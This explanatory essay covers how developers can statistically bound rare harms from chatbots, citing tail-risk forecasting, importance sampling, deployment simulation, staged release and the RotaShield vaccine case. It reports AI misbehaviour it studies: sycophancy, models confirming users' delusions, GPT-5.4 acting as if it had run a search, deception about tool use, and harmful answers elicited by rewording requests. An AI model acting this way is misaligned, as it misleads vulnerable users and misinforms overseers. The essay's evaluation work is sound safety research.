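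A bound on the share of people affected depends on the number of users tested. If none of 500 users has a severe outcome, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, however many conversations each user had. In a population of 1.2 billion, 0.6% is 7.2 million people. Different users' outcomes can also be linked. For example, many users might copy the same prompt from a video, and a test held a month before the video came out would miss all of those cases.

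A developer who writes 100 variations on each of 100 scenarios has 10,000 prompts but perhaps not many more than 100 independent ones. The opposite approach, asking many different questions once each, can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to obtain people's banking details. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

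An AI judge scored these answers, and judges make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if every answer were harmless. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because for one of the other models only 18% of requests produced a flagged answer. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the small chance of a harmful answer with fewer samples. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change that chance by several orders of magnitude, so a developer with only a clean set of test prompts should treat a good answer to one wording as weak evidence about the next.

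### People who are missing from the test

A test with no severe outcomes is evidence mainly about the kinds of people who took part. Suppose a company excludes anyone with a history of serious mental illness, perhaps for good ethical reasons, and this removes the most vulnerable 1% of users. If 10,000 others use the model without a severe outcome, the upper bound on the risk for the remaining 99% is 3 in 10,000. The test gives no bound for the excluded 1%, which would be 12 million people. If 1 in 100 of them suffered severe harm, that would be 120,000 people, and even a much larger test with the same exclusion would not detect it.

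People in crisis may be missing from a test even if nobody excludes them, because they may not volunteer or may drop out, as may have happened in the trial by Fang and colleagues. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini made the general point that software test cases must statistically resemble real use. At the time, nobody knew how to use results from one setting to predict a program's reliability in another.

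Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models answer billions a day. They propose forecasting the worst cases from a small test, but their main forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. A trial release to real users makes that assumption more realistic, but it can't show how use will change, for instance when people who first wanted help with spreadsheets begin to discuss their marriages.

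### Simulated users

A developer could get millions of trials by having AI models play the users. Transluce tested replies to people in crisis this way, averaging roughly 650 conversations per model version. If a version gave no bad replies in 650 independent conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 0.5%. Running more conversations would lower that bound at little cost.

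A test with simulated users can put an upper bound on how often the model writes a particular kind of reply to them. It can't directly measure harms such as lost sleep or hospital admissions, because simulated users don't experience them. To estimate harm from that bound, the developer needs to know how often real people write similar messages and how they respond to the reply. A simulated user may also accept a helpful suggestion too easily, or stop after ten messages when a real person would continue until morning.

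In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and noted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible for other software. The main doubts then shifted to whether testers could trust the simulation and the procedure for deciding whether each result was correct. If there is a 10% chance that simulated users are too unlike real ones for the results to mean anything, running a million more simulated conversations will not reduce that chance.

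### Harm that comes late or goes unnoticed

Morrin's argument that risk often builds over days or weeks is a problem for short tests. If a delusion usually takes six weeks to become severe, a four-week test will probably find nothing, even if the model is very dangerous. Suppose that only 20% of the severe outcomes caused by a model would appear within four weeks, and that the researchers detect half of those because some participants stop replying. The bound on the eventual rate is then

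*3 ÷ (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3%*

or 3.6 million people out of 1.2 billion, ten times the original figure. The two shares are invented, but a developer who leaves them out is assuming that both are 100%.

Adding people doesn't fix a test that is too short. Following 130,000 people for four weeks and following 10,000 people for a year both provide 130,000 four-week periods of use, but they are equally informative only if the risk is the same in the first month as in the twelfth. Butler and Finelli noted that testing is even harder when the failure rate changes over time, because testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

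### When one case outweighs all the others

Counting cases treats them as equal, but a developer may also want to know their average severity. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 incidents give someone a few bad days, which we score as 1, and the remaining one is a catastrophe, which we score as 10,000. The true average is about 11. A sample of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case its average is 1. If it contains one, its average is about 101. The average over many such samples would be correct, but about nine in ten would individually give an average that is too low by a factor of 11.

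Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, has long warned that when a distribution has a heavy tail, the sample mean usually falls below the true mean, because most samples miss the rare cases that contribute much of the total. This error shrinks only slowly as the sample grows. If harm follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, and the worst 20% of incidents account for 80% of the harm, then the worst one in 10,000 account for 28% of it. A sample of 10,000 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none of these.

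Harm to one person has a limit, so a Pareto distribution probably exaggerates how extreme individual cases can be. It may fit better when one incident can hurt many people, as when a deluded user attacks others. Either way, the average severity in a test with few severe cases is a poor basis for a safety claim. A developer can instead give separate bounds for outcomes such as hospital admissions and deaths, which only requires counting the cases of each.

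### Testing more of the people at risk

If 10,000 people join a test at random, only about 100 of them will come from the most vulnerable 1%. If the outcome never occurs in the test, that shows only that the risk for this group is below about 3%. A developer could learn more by recruiting 5,000 vulnerable users and 5,000 others, an approach called stratified sampling.

The results then need reweighting. Suppose ten people come to severe harm, all of them vulnerable. The raw rate is 10 in 10,000, which would be 1.2 million people among 1.2 billion. But vulnerable people are half of the test and only 1% of users. Weighting each group by its real share gives

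*0.01 × (10 ÷ 5,000) + 0.99 × (0 ÷ 5,000) = 0.00002*

or 24,000 people.

Suppose instead that nobody in either group is harmed. The bound for vulnerable users is now 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is 50 times lower than before. But the bound for all users gets worse, because the test includes only half as many ordinary users, who make up 99% of the population. It improves only if the developer can justify assuming that ordinary users face less risk.

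| Assumed risk to ordinary users | Bound with 10,000 random users | Bound with 5,000 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 360,000 people | 713,000 people |
| At most equal to vulnerable users' risk | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| At most 1/50 of it | 360,000 | 21,000 |
| At most 1/1,000 of it | 360,000 | 7,900 |

In the last two rows, recruiting more vulnerable people makes the test much more informative. But nobody has measured the ratio between the two groups' risks, and the test can't be used to estimate it, since there were no cases in either group.

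The assumption also becomes less plausible if the developer can't reliably identify vulnerable people. Suppose their true risk is 1 in 100 and everyone else's is 1 in 100,000, a ratio of 1,000. If screening puts half of the vulnerable people in the ordinary group, the average risk in that group rises to about 6 in 100,000, and the ratio falls to around 170.

Asking people at high risk to use a product that might harm them also raises an ethical problem. Responsible testers would check on them regularly and step in when someone got worse, which would prevent some of the outcomes the trial was supposed to count. The rate among unsupervised users could therefore be higher than the rate measured in the trial.

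### Adding what is already known

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian analysis also uses what was known before the test, by starting with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for each possible rate based on that knowledge, and updating it with the results.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A substance used in medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new one on 167 patients, and none has a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new substance's risk, which is 12 times the old substance's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with the same average risk as the old substance, 0.15%, and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients had no reaction, their upper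 bound was 0.11%.

Their prior is worth only about 28 patients' data. Yet before any patient tried the new substance, that prior already gave almost a 90% chance that it was safer than the old one, and about a two-thirds chance that its risk was below one in a million. Much of the reassurance therefore came from the prior. Winkler and colleagues show that priors meant to express ignorance don't avoid this problem. With this clean result, the bounds they give can range from nearly zero to 1.8%.

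The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose the previous model caused three severe outcomes among 300,000 carefully monitored users, and the developer treats this as equally good evidence about the new model. Before any testing, a standard Bayesian calculation gives the new model a 95% upper bound of about 25,200 people out of 1.2 billion. After 10,000 people use the new model without a severe outcome, the bound falls to about 24,400. Almost all of the evidence comes from the old model, so the bound depends on whether the two models affect people in the same way. A 10% chance that the new model is quite different would undermine the 95% confidence.

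Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers could justify priors this strong. In one of their examples, someone tests a program for a thousand hours to show that it will typically run for a million before failing. That person essentially has to believe the claim before the test starts. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might hope. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand, and a developer has applied it successfully *n* times, the chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe models, that is 6/7, or about 86%, even if all five really were safe and the sixth is the same kind of model.

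Bayesian methods still have an advantage when a rate is used in a further calculation. James Smith, who co-wrote the paper, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if calculated with the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% with the average rate from a Bayesian analysis. The upper bound was a cautious assumption about the test, but it made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, a developer who used an upper bound for the false-alarm rate of a system that detects users in crisis would mistake too many real emergencies for errors.

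### The claims that a clean test supports

If 10,000 independent users complete the four-week test and researchers learn of no hospital admissions, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the admission rate is below 3 in 10,000. This claim applies only to admissions that the follow-up would have detected, among people like the participants who use the same version in the same way for four weeks.

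| Broader claim | What it needs besides the clean test |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 3 in 10,000 a year | A longer test, since even a constant risk at the four-week bound would add up to about 39 in 10,000 |
| Vulnerable users are safe | A separate bound from enough vulnerable users |
| The next version will be as safe | Evidence that the two versions affect people in the same way |
| The model doesn't raise the risk | A comparison with similar people who don't use it |
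| The model never causes severe harm | More than any finite test can provide |

The developer doesn't need a comparison group for the narrow claim. The admissions that the model causes are a subset of all admissions, so an upper limit on the total is also an upper limit on those. This works only if the outcome is rare enough that a test that finds no cases is believable. If 1 in 1,000 people have a severe crisis in a normal year, a year-long test of 10,000 people should find about ten, even if the chatbot has no effect. A developer who reported none would almost certainly have missed some or tested unusually healthy people.

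## Forecasting rare outputs beyond the test sample

If a model answers 1,000 test queries without a bad reply, the rule of three puts the rate of bad replies below 3 in 1,000. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, that limit still allows up to 7.8 million bad replies a day. The test records every query as a pass, although some may have come much closer to failing than others. A developer who measures how close each one came can forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

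### How likely one query is to fail

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a different reply each time. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a new reply to it will contain a specified kind of output. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are watching him, and the model would confirm his belief in one reply out of 1,000. The model will almost certainly pass a test that sends his message once, but measuring the elicitation probability would give 0.001, which is much more worrying than one in a billion.

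Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. They first convert each probability *p* into a score:

*score = −ln(−ln p)*

| Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 10 | −0.83 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.37 |
| 99 in 100 | 4.60 |

The score has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can continue indefinitely without implying a probability above 1.

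Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and compare each with how rare a score that high was. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly one in 1,000, and the tenth highest as one in 100. They then fit a straight line:

*score that one query in n exceeds = c + d × ln n*

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the forecast score of the riskiest query. Suppose that, according to the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. These two probabilities have scores of −2.44 and −1.93, so each further tenfold increase in queries adds 0.51.

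| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 million | 22% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no bad replies. More careful measurement of the same queries suggests that the worst query in 100,000 would get a bad reply about one time in 12.

### Why extreme value theory suggests a line

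Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a value *x* is

*1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β)*

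and μ and β set the distribution's position and spread. When *x* is large, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the chance is then −(*x* − μ)/β, which falls in a straight line as *x* rises. Setting the chance to 1/*n* gives *x* = μ + β ln *n*, which is the line that Jones and colleagues fit.

The theorem leaves open which of the three families the scores belong to, and Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel family with an analogy. When developers use more computing power to train a model, the logarithm of its prediction error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Searching more and more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of search for an extreme, so it might follow a similar pattern.

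This is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show how large a test has to be before its ten highest scores lie on the line. If the scores followed a bell curve, for example, their maximum would eventually approach a Gumbel distribution, but the tail would keep bending, so a straight line fitted to a small test would rise too fast and overestimate the risk in a very large set.

### How accurate the forecasts were

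Jones and colleagues had an AI write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They calculated the probability that a model would answer each query with one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test sample and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a lognormal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and infers the extremes from their average and spread.

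| Measure | Line through the top ten | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that underestimated the worst query | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the worst query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error for the share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the worst query was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, a factor of over 1,000. Many of these misses probably involve tiny probabilities. A forecast of one in a trillion is a thousand times too low if the truth is one in a billion, but neither probability would worry a developer much.

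Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance, and the line produced fewer than half as many underestimates as the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time. The line did so less often, so it tends to overestimate. In another experiment, the overestimates grew as the forecasts reached further beyond the test sample, as a bending tail would cause.

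The fixed sentence is a crude target because a model can word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 replies to each query and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts never extend more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. A day of ChatGPT use is more than six orders of magnitude larger than a test of 1,000 queries. The forecasts also have no error ranges, although they depend on just ten queries. In the invented example, if the one-in-1,000 point had been 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 23% instead of 8.3%.

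### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Measuring small elicitation probabilities is expensive. To see ten instances of a 1-in-10,000 failure, a developer needs about 100,000 replies to a single query. Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with *importance sampling*. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each reply to correct for the difference:

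*estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(reply) ÷ q(reply)] × h(reply)*

Here *k* is the number of replies, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the real model and the altered version would write that exact reply. The last term, *h*, is 1 if a judge considers the reply harmful and 0 if not. Suppose there are only two possible bad replies:

| Reply | Probability in the real model | Probability in the altered version | Weight |
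|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reply A | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.000267 |
| Bad reply B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Harmless replies | 0.9999 | 0.5 | Not needed, since *h* is 0 |

If ten draws from the altered version produce A three times and B twice, the estimate is (3 × 0.000267 + 2 × 0.0001) ÷ 10 = 0.0001, which is the true risk. With four As and one B, the estimate would be 0.000117. Ten draws from the real model would contain no bad reply 99.9% of the time.

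The estimate is right on average because the altered version writes a reply with probability *q* and the weight multiplies this by *p*/*q*, leaving *p*. But a single estimate can be badly wrong if the altered version rarely writes something that the real model does write. Suppose the real model also gives bad reply C with probability 0.0001, while the altered version gives it only once in a million replies. The true risk is now 0.0002. If each run draws 1,000 replies, C never appears in about 999 of every 1,000 runs, and the estimate in those runs stays near 0.0001, half the true risk. In the remaining run, C gets a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate to about 0.1, which brings the average over all the runs up to 0.0002.

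Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary sampling of 10,000 replies per query and got similar results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, which they tested with leading but harmless questions. It reduced the number of samples most when bad replies were rarest.

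The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, a sample of 10,000 ordinary replies will contain no failures 37% of the time, and the researchers left out queries for which ordinary sampling found none. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own models but an outside auditor usually can't.

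### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues had another AI reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 ways, without trying to trick the model. For one request, the riskiest wording raised the estimated risk in Llama 3.1 8B from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700, a factor of 10,000. The highest of 25 estimates is probably partly luck, but the researchers also found a large difference when they sampled 100 fresh replies to each of 100 requests. In that check, 11% of the original wordings produced at least one harmful reply, compared with 61% of the riskiest rewordings.

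Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their reworded queries to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting real use, because the split was random and different wordings of the same request probably ended up on both sides.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested several other estimators on very small models, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs triggering the rare output often found none and estimated exactly zero. One method that avoided this problem tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates, which miss real failures, relative to overestimates, which waste auditors' time.

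*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders can use because it needs only a model's replies. The method breaks a rare event into less rare steps. To study excessively long replies, for example, a tester could find the prompts that produce the longest tenth of replies, generate similar prompts whose replies are at least as long, and take the longest tenth again. Four steps reach a length that only 1 prompt in 10,000 would produce. The researchers applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But a formula generated the prompts, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. The method also needs a graded measure of severity. Length is easy to measure, but a developer would have to devise a scale for how strongly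 a reply confirms a delusion.

### From a bad output to harm

Even a perfect forecast of outputs would not be a forecast of harm, which also depends on who reads them. The chance that a conversation causes severe harm is

*P(harm) = Σ P(situation) × P(output | situation) × P(harm | output, person)*

where the vertical bar means "given". A situation includes both the person and the conversation so far, and the sum covers every combination of situation and output. Harm here means harm that would not have happened without the output. Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues estimate the middle factor, and Jones and colleagues also forecast how it varies across a given set of queries.

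Suppose an imaginary service has 100 million conversations a day, and its developer knows the first two factors exactly.

| Situation | Share of conversations | Chance of a bad reply | Bad replies a day | Chance that a bad reply causes severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild suspicion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 |
| Acute crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 500 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 |

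Bad replies cause an estimated 0.051 to 51 cases of severe harm a day, or about 19 to 18,600 a year. Better forecasts of the model's outputs would not narrow this range. Without any evidence about the last factor, the developer could only be certain that there is at most one case per bad reply, or about 550,000 a year.

Forecasters also have to multiply the factors within each situation before adding the results. At the high end, the average chance of a bad reply across the two situations is 1.4%, and the average chance that a bad reply would cause harm is 1%. Multiplying these averages gives 15 cases a day, while multiplying within each situation first gives 51, because the model fails most often with the people its failures are most likely to harm. Training that rewards users' approval could strengthen this link.

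Research on medical advice shows that output quality alone can be a poor guide to the last factor. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of imaginary patients and asked what might be wrong and what to do. When three AI models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

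The transcripts explain some of the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out important symptoms. Users also often left the right suggestion out of their final answers. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

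Simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people. The study used older models, and participants may try harder when they are ill themselves, so the gap could be smaller today. The study also measured how well people used good advice rather than how much bad advice hurt them. But a developer who had tested the models without real users would have greatly overestimated how much they helped people.

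### Replaying real conversations

The first two factors are easier to measure together. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's method for doing this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The company takes conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then counts the bad replies. Because the conversations are a random sample of real ones, common and rare situations appear in roughly their true proportions. OpenAI has started using this method alongside its other checks before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

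The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared their forecasts with what happened after release. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving users about tool use, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, since many rates barely changed. But of the 11 rates that changed by at least half, the simulation was closer than that assumption for eight.

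The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect to be fixable.

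A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The sample also leaves out temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. If people in distress are more likely to choose these options, the sample will underrepresent them.

### Conversations with many turns

These forecasts mainly concern single replies. Angell and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling to whole conversations by multiplying the weights of successive replies. This requires a simulated user to write the messages between replies, so the result depends on how realistic that user is. Multiplying weights also makes estimates less stable. If each reply's weight were either 2 or ½, the weight of a 20-reply conversation could range from about one millionth to one million, and a few conversations could determine the whole estimate.

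Replaying real conversations avoids the need for a simulated user, but the earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old model. Suppose every conversation has 50 replies, and a new model has a 2% chance of confirming a user's delusion in any reply, rising to 30% once the conversation contains an earlier confirmation. The old model has only a 0.1% chance per reply of making the first confirmation, so most of its conversations contain none. Testing the new model on the old model's conversations would therefore find confirmations in about 2.7% of replies. After release, the earlier replies would be the new model's own, and the rate would be about 12%.

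In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This result is reassuring about the misbehaviours they track across ordinary use, but it is much weaker evidence about delusions that develop over weeks. Those delusions make up so little of ordinary use that a large error in forecasting them might go unnoticed.

### When people start using the model differently

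A forecast also goes out of date if people start using the model in new ways. Suppose a model gives a bad reply in one in a million ordinary conversations, but in one in ten conversations with someone in an acute crisis. If crises make up 1 in 100,000 conversations, there will be about two bad replies per million conversations. If a new voice feature attracts more lonely people and crises rise to 1 in 10,000, there will be about 11. The rate is more than five times as high, although the additional crises make up less than 0.01% of conversations.

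Changes in use mattered less for the misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues measured. They estimate that changes in the conversations alone would have made their GPT-5.4 forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. Forecasts for the GPT-5 models based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of only 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent data. But they say this isn't evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. Jones and colleagues point out that people looking for harmful information may also change their queries once they learn how a new model responds.

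The three-factor sum makes some of these changes easier to handle. If the developer has measured the rate of bad replies in crises separately, it can recalculate the total for ten times as many crises without running the model again, but it can't do this for a situation that wasn't in the test.

### Harm without a bad output

Estimating an elicitation probability requires a rule for deciding whether an output is bad. A grader who checks each reply by itself would record a probability of zero for both the rent answers and the true but one-sided facts that misled some of the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' study.

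An estimate of harm that counts only bad replies can therefore miss harm from acceptable ones. In the imaginary service, 9,500 people in acute crisis receive an acceptable reply each day. If 1 in 1,000 of those replies contributed to severe harm that a better reply would have avoided, the estimate would miss about 3,500 cases a year.

Grading longer stretches of conversation can reveal some of these patterns. Suppose a balanced chatbot would choose facts that support the user's opinion half the time, and a sycophantic one does so 80% of the time. A developer couldn't tell them apart from a single reply. Over 20 replies, the sycophantic chatbot would support the user about 16 times, while a balanced one would do so at least 16 times in only about 0.6% of conversations. The developer could then use the same methods as for single replies to measure how often a simulated user's script produces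 a conversation this one-sided.

The hard part is defining balance. If most of the evidence on rent caps favours one side, an honest chatbot will also favour it. To tell an honest answer from a flattering one, the grader would need to know which facts the chatbot left out, or how it would have answered a user with the opposite opinion.

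## What can be bounded after release

Once a model is public, its developer no longer has to guess who will use it or what they will ask. Release can also supply much of the evidence that tests lack, because real users follow advice, lose sleep and come back the next night. Collecting that evidence exposes people to whatever harm the tests missed. How many people are hurt depends on how fast the developer expands access and how much of the harm it notices.

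### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first and moves on to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. Suppose *n* users complete the first stage and none has a severe outcome. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 3/*n*. If the next stage is ten times as large, it could be expected to produce up to

*10n × 3/n = 30*

cases at 95% confidence. The size of the first stage cancels out, so this limit is the same after 1,000 clean users as after a million. A developer who went straight from 10,000 users to everyone would be risking the 360,000 cases calculated earlier.

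The limit of 30 assumes that the developer hears about every case. If it hears about only 5% of them, then after a stage with no known cases it can conclude only that the true rate is below 3/(0.05*n*) = 60/*n*, and the next stage could produce about 600 cases. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a stage of 100,000 users would produce about ten cases, and there is a 61% chance that the developer would hear of none. In that event, it would expand to a million users and harm about 100 more people.

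Detecting 5% of cases is close to what happens in medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions never reached the systems that collect reports. For serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

If a delusion takes six weeks to become severe, each stage also has to last at least that long, so five tenfold steps would take more than half a year. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, the next version would arrive before the second stage ended.

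In a large release stage, some users will have severe crises even if the new model has no effect. If 1 in 1,000 people have one in a normal year, about 115 in a million users will have one within six weeks. From that stage on, the developer needs a comparison group to tell whether the model changes the rate. It can create one by choosing at random who gets the new model first. If it lets volunteers go first, it will be comparing enthusiasts with everyone else.

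### A vaccine that passed its trials

Drug regulators have long relied on monitoring after approval, because trials are too small to find rare harms. In August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Earlier trials had given some reason to worry about intussusception, an obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a historical account by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that intussusception occurred in five of 10,054 infants who received RotaShield or similar candidate vaccines, and in one of 4,633 who received a placebo.

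The rate was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but there were only six cases. Even if the vaccines had no effect, there would be a 39% chance that at least five of the six would fall in the vaccinated group, which was larger. The manufacturer listed the condition on the label as a possible side effect, and government advisers recommended watching for it.

By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception to the national system for adverse events after vaccination. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, compares the reports with the number expected without the vaccine. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, so 14 to 16 cases should have occurred by chance within a week of a dose. The comparable number of reports was 11. Taken at face value, the reports gave no sign of extra risk.

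CDC was worried anyway, because it knew that many cases go unreported. Two small studies also suggested a higher risk after vaccination. In a Californian health plan, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, all five vaccinated infants with the condition had become ill within two weeks of a dose. Neither study was large enough to be conclusive, but CDC recommended postponing vaccination. The delay did little harm in most of the country, where the rotavirus season was still months away.

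Larger investigations then found that the risk was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose. That meant one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants, so the original trials would have contained only one or two. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that new ones took another eight years to be licensed. CDC estimated at the time that rotavirus was killing 600,000 young children a year worldwide, so the caution also did harm.

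*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes Merck's trial of its own vaccine, RotaTeq, in about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. But the researchers expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants, so they set out to show that the relative risk was no more than ten.

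The trial met that goal, and the risk was similar with the vaccine and the placebo. But *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites later studies in five countries that found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants vaccinated with RotaTeq or a similar vaccine. Among the roughly 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial, that would be about 0.4 to 2 extra cases, too few to notice.

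### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

Every infant who received RotaShield got the same product, and clinics knew the date of each dose, so CDC could look for a condition that shows up on an X-ray in the week it was most likely to appear. Chatbot use has no fixed dose, since one user sends a single message while another talks all night. There is also no scan that can confirm that a conversation contributed to a delusion.

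Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that a model that adapts to its users no longer has one stable behaviour. Each user's history shapes the replies, so two people may not be using the same product, and an average "exposure" is hard to define.

Developers also change their models often. A man who becomes ill after eight months of conversations may have talked to three or four versions, and he may have become more trusting with each. Investigators could not attribute his illness to the version he was using at the end.

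American vaccine manufacturers must pass on every adverse event that anyone reports to them, but in most places chatbot developers have no similar duty. A psychiatrist who suspects that a chatbot worsened a patient's illness usually has no comparable system for reporting it, which is one reason Morrin wants clinicians to build one.

In other ways, a chatbot developer is better placed than CDC was. CDC never learned exactly how many infants had received RotaShield, whereas a developer records which account used which version and when. It can also assign versions at random and withdraw a version from everyone within about a day.

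### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the tests.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of replies users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

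Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which grade a model's answers to prepared prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

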